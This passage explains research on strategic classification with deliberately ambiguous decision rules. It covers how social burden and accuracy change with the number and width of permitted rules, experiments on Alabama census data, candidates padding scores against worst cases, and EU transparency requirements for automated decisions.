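The social burden doesn't always rise with the number of rules. If the real rule stays the same, adding another possible rule can only make it harder to be sure of acceptance. But with more rules to choose from, the designer can choose a less demanding one. In another test on artificial data, the burden fell at first as the list of rules grew, then rose moderately.

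They also used census data from Alabama to predict who has a job, publishing a range for each weight. Accuracy improved as the permitted ranges widened, then levelled off before the limit, so the best amount of ambiguity was less than the maximum. The ranges had to be part of the design from the start. When they added wide ranges to an ordinary strategic classifier after training it, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. As in the artificial tests, they simulated people's responses.

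All of this depends on people preparing for the worst case. A candidate with an honest score of 2.8 might guess that the real mark is 3.0, add 0.2 points of padding and pass. The guess becomes safer every year, because candidates compare results and coaches can work out the real mark. The board could draw a new mark from the range for each exam, but in some years it would then fail good candidates who had trusted their own work. A regulator may also insist on more openness. Björkegren and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. A list of rules the board never intends to use might not provide that.
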